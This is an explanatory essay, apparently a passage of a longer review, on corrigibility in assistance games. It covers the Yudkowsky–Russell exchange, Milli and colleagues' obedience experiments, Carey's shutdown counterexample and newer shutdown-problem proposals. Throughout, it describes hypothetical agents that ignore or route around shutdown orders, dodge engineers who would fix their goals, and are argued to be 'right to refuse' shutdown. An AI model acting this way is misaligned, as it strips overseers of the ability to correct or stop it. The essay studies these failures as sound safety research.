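*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange on this between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Yudkowsky says that an agent stops exploring, even if it is still uncertain, once it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its doubts. In his view, the agent can foresee reaching that point, so it will defend itself now so that it can act when it gets there.

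Doubts that an agent can never resolve don't make it any more deferential. Yudkowsky's *Moral uncertainty* gives the example of an agent whose utility function depends on how a quantum coin landed inside a sealed box that has since been blown up. The agent can never find out how the coin landed, so it behaves as if it had one fixed utility function, the average of the two possibilities. It then has the usual reasons to protect that function.

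This helps the user if the item belongs at one of the two addresses, because it arrives sooner. But suppose the item is a heater that the manufacturer has recalled, and the user wants to return it to the shop. The designer never included the shop among the robot's candidate goals. However much the robot learns about whether the user prefers home or the office, it will still deliver the dangerous heater to one of them. The 2022 essay has a similar example, an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is curious about the colour, but no answer will make it question whether to make paperclips.

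### Is the right goal on the list?

Russell objects that the paperclip AI must have started with a prior that gave zero probability to every goal except paperclips in one of three colours. He also thinks a small error in the prior would be tolerable. If the prior left out the true objective but included one that gave people 99.9% of the benefit, they would probably still be far better off than without the machine's help.

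That is a claim about outcomes, and a nearly complete list of human concerns, such as the delivery robot's, which lacks only the shop, might not produce a nearly perfect outcome. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed but incomplete account of someone's preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses.

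Russell's other objection is that "keep observing" is an action like any other. Unless the robot is sure the user would allow it, the robot should announce its plan to keep observing and give the user the chance to switch it off. This follows from the off-switch theorem if the user always chooses correctly. In the calendar example, though, a user who switches the robot off loses 0.15 under both goals on the robot's list. The robot must then think the user is making a mistake, so the theorem no longer applies.

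One defense of assistance games treats a bad prior as a separate problem. It assumes that the true objective is on the robot's list of possible goals and that the robot weighs evidence properly. If shutdown is worse under every goal on the list, it is also worse under the true objective, so the robot is right to refuse and the user should want it to.

I find this convincing as far as it goes, but people want an off switch because the list, the reading of the evidence or the code might be wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect learning rule would produce a machine we could safely leave to act alone. But he objects that this machine still wouldn't let anyone switch it off, and neither would a machine whose designers had left out a line of code.

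The two sides therefore largely agree about how such an agent would behave. They disagree about whether its learning procedure would reach the right answer given unlimited data. Full updating does no harm if it would, but otherwise the agent's uncertainty only postpones the conflict. Yudkowsky thinks any rule we can now state would end up far from human values. Russell expects a broad enough prior to converge gradually on them, and the agent to act cautiously and ask permission in the meantime.

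A delay might still be useful. If machines still have much to learn, people may have time to improve the learning rule. And if designers had a prior they trusted, they could run the learning and inspect the result before letting any machine act on it.

### Obeying less as it learns more

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders from a human over many rounds. In each round, the human orders the robot to take one of ten actions. Each action has ten features, such as speed or noise, and the robot doesn't know how much the human cares about each feature. The human usually gives good orders but sometimes makes mistakes. The robot estimates the human's preferences from all the orders so far, then either obeys or does something else.

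"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proves that a robot with a correct model, acting on the average of its beliefs, never does worse in expectation than one that always obeys. Unconditional obedience is optimal only if the human never makes a mistake. As the robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows an order only when that order is the best available action. The robot eventually gains most from its independence when the human is least reliable, though it also takes longer to learn from such a human.

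These results change if the robot's model is wrong. When Milli and colleagues left out features that the human cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a fully obedient one. When they added irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than a fully obedient one. They concluded that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

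Whether a robot follows orders also depends on how it estimates the human's preferences. One robot uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the set of preferences that makes the human's orders most probable, without any prior. It follows the first order it receives as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best one. Misjudging how careless the human is doesn't change its actions, because the error affects the scale of its estimate but not its ranking of the actions. The robot that would be optimal with a perfect model has neither guarantee.

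Milli and colleagues used the first property to build a warning system. The robot obeys its first ten orders whatever it thinks of them, and checks for each one whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had received. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing from its model, and just as well when none were.

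### Errors that learning can't reach

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this approach to shutdown is a strength or a flaw, with Milli and colleagues on one side and Ryan Carey on the other. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey considers a robot whose designers made a mistake in the reward function, so that learning about the human's preferences doesn't help.

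In his example, the human's preference θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the robot scores the risky action at 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot then prefers the risky action whether θ is 0 or 1. It can accurately forecast what it would learn about θ and see that none of it would change its choice. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the risky action leads to a loss of 50.

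| Shutdown arrangement | What the faulty robot does | Can the human expect to gain? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | No |
| The robot must obey at the button | Shuts down | Yes, 0.9 on average |
| The robot must obey, but can go around the button | Goes around it | No |
| The robot gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as a working robot also does | No, the result is 0 |

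Carey also describes an error that would get past the ten-order test. Suppose the robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. While the human chooses the good one, the robot appears to predict every order correctly. Once it is free to act, it always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately and that works even when much of the rest of the system is wrong.

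The heater example shows how a false model distorts foresight. The robot plans to ask "home or office?" and expects to hear one or the other, but the user shouts "stop" instead. If the robot treats the shout as a slip of the tongue that has a 0.5% probability whichever address is right, it learns nothing from it, like the earlier robot whose designer assumed that users shout at random.

A little doubt about the list can make a large difference. Suppose the robot assigns a 0.1% probability to "neither address is right", and expects the user to shout "stop" 90% of the time in that case. That probability rises to about 15% after one shout and, if slips are independent, to about 97% after a second. The designer still has to specify what people would do if the list were wrong, and what the robot should do then, such as handing the item back. A mistake in either could bring back the original problem.

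### Learning about the goal, ignoring changes to the learning

The compromise that Everitt and colleagues suggest combines direct learning about the goal with a TI-ignoring agent's indifference to changes in the learning process. In the notation used earlier for learning processes, the agent chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ P(h | π) × Σ Pₖ(R | h) × R(h),

where Pₖ is the learning rule in force now. As with Dewey's formula, the agent can see the value of asking a question. But it uses Pₖ to score every history, even one in which an engineer replaces the rule halfway through, and it plans as though its later actions will follow Pₖ too.

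| Type of agent | An answer about the address | A new learning rule that includes the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | Seeks it if it is worth the trip | May resist, judging the new rule by the old one |
| TI-ignoring | Neither seeks nor avoids it | Neither seeks nor avoids it |
| Combined | Seeks it if it is worth the trip | Neither seeks nor avoids it |

If the user replaces a faulty learning rule with one that keeps the current reward function, the robot becomes an ordinary TI-ignoring agent, and the user can correct its goal directly. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection, because people can still edit the agent's learning rule.

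Foreseeing its own learning doesn't automatically make an agent accept being switched off. If the robot models shutdown as an ordinary event that prevents a delivery, it still has a reason to slip away. The robot doesn't plan for new rules, so the user could get around this by installing one that makes standing still the best action. Or the designer could have the robot treat shutdown as an override of its actions, as in the work on safe interruption.

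Even then, the robot is indifferent only to the change of rule itself, and may care about its side effects. Suppose an engineer's visit would delay the delivery, with a penalty of 0.05, and the robot could avoid the engineer for a penalty of 0.02. It would avoid the engineer because that penalty is smaller, and the faulty rule would stay in place. If a visit also counted as evidence under the existing rule, the robot could have a reason to cause one.

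Like Armstrong's indifferent agent, the robot also has no reason to maintain the equipment that lets people change its rule. And someone has to notice that the learning has gone wrong in time to intervene. Everitt and colleagues make formal claims about the two components but no such claim about the combination, which they describe in a single paragraph, so these difficulties remain to be worked out.

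### Deference that doesn't depend on doubt

Several recent proposals are designed to make an agent accept shutdown without relying on its uncertainty about the goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* objects that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve the human's utility function, and that nobody yet knows how to ensure this. The paper's own method applies to any goal.

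*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no single reward function can meet all five standard criteria for corrigibility, or openness to correction, across a class of problems in which the agent can shut down or rewrite its rewards. It proposes using several reward functions in a strict order of priority, with safety first. The agent uses the task reward only to choose among the actions that the safety rewards leave open. However much it expects to learn about the task, it can't give up a safety requirement to do the task better.

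*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the assistance game but adds a shutdown instruction, and the value of obeying it doesn't depend on the task. The philosopher Elliott Thornley would instead give an agent incomplete preferences, so that it has no preference between a longer and a shorter run. *The Veto Variable* points out that this approach wouldn't require the agent to be uncertain about the goal.

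Thornley's version of the shutdown problem requires an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, and not to cause or prevent the pressing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether designers should ask for this. It considers any request to shut down, and allows the desired response to vary with the circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing such requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. A direct learning agent might do this if it could recognise the catastrophe, but the robot with the recalled heater could not.

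It is also unclear whether real systems will be uncertain about their goals in the way these models assume. *The Veto Variable* conjectures that they will usually have settled goals, but acknowledges rival views. Christiano, for example, suggests that training could make openness to correction stable by rewarding deference and penalising avoiding shutdown. He argues that an agent with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences may still know that the overseer would want its successors to share those preferences. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* criticises the idea that a roughly correctable agent will become more correctable as people find and fix its faults. People can only fix those faults if the agent doesn't interfere, so it must be open to correction from the start.
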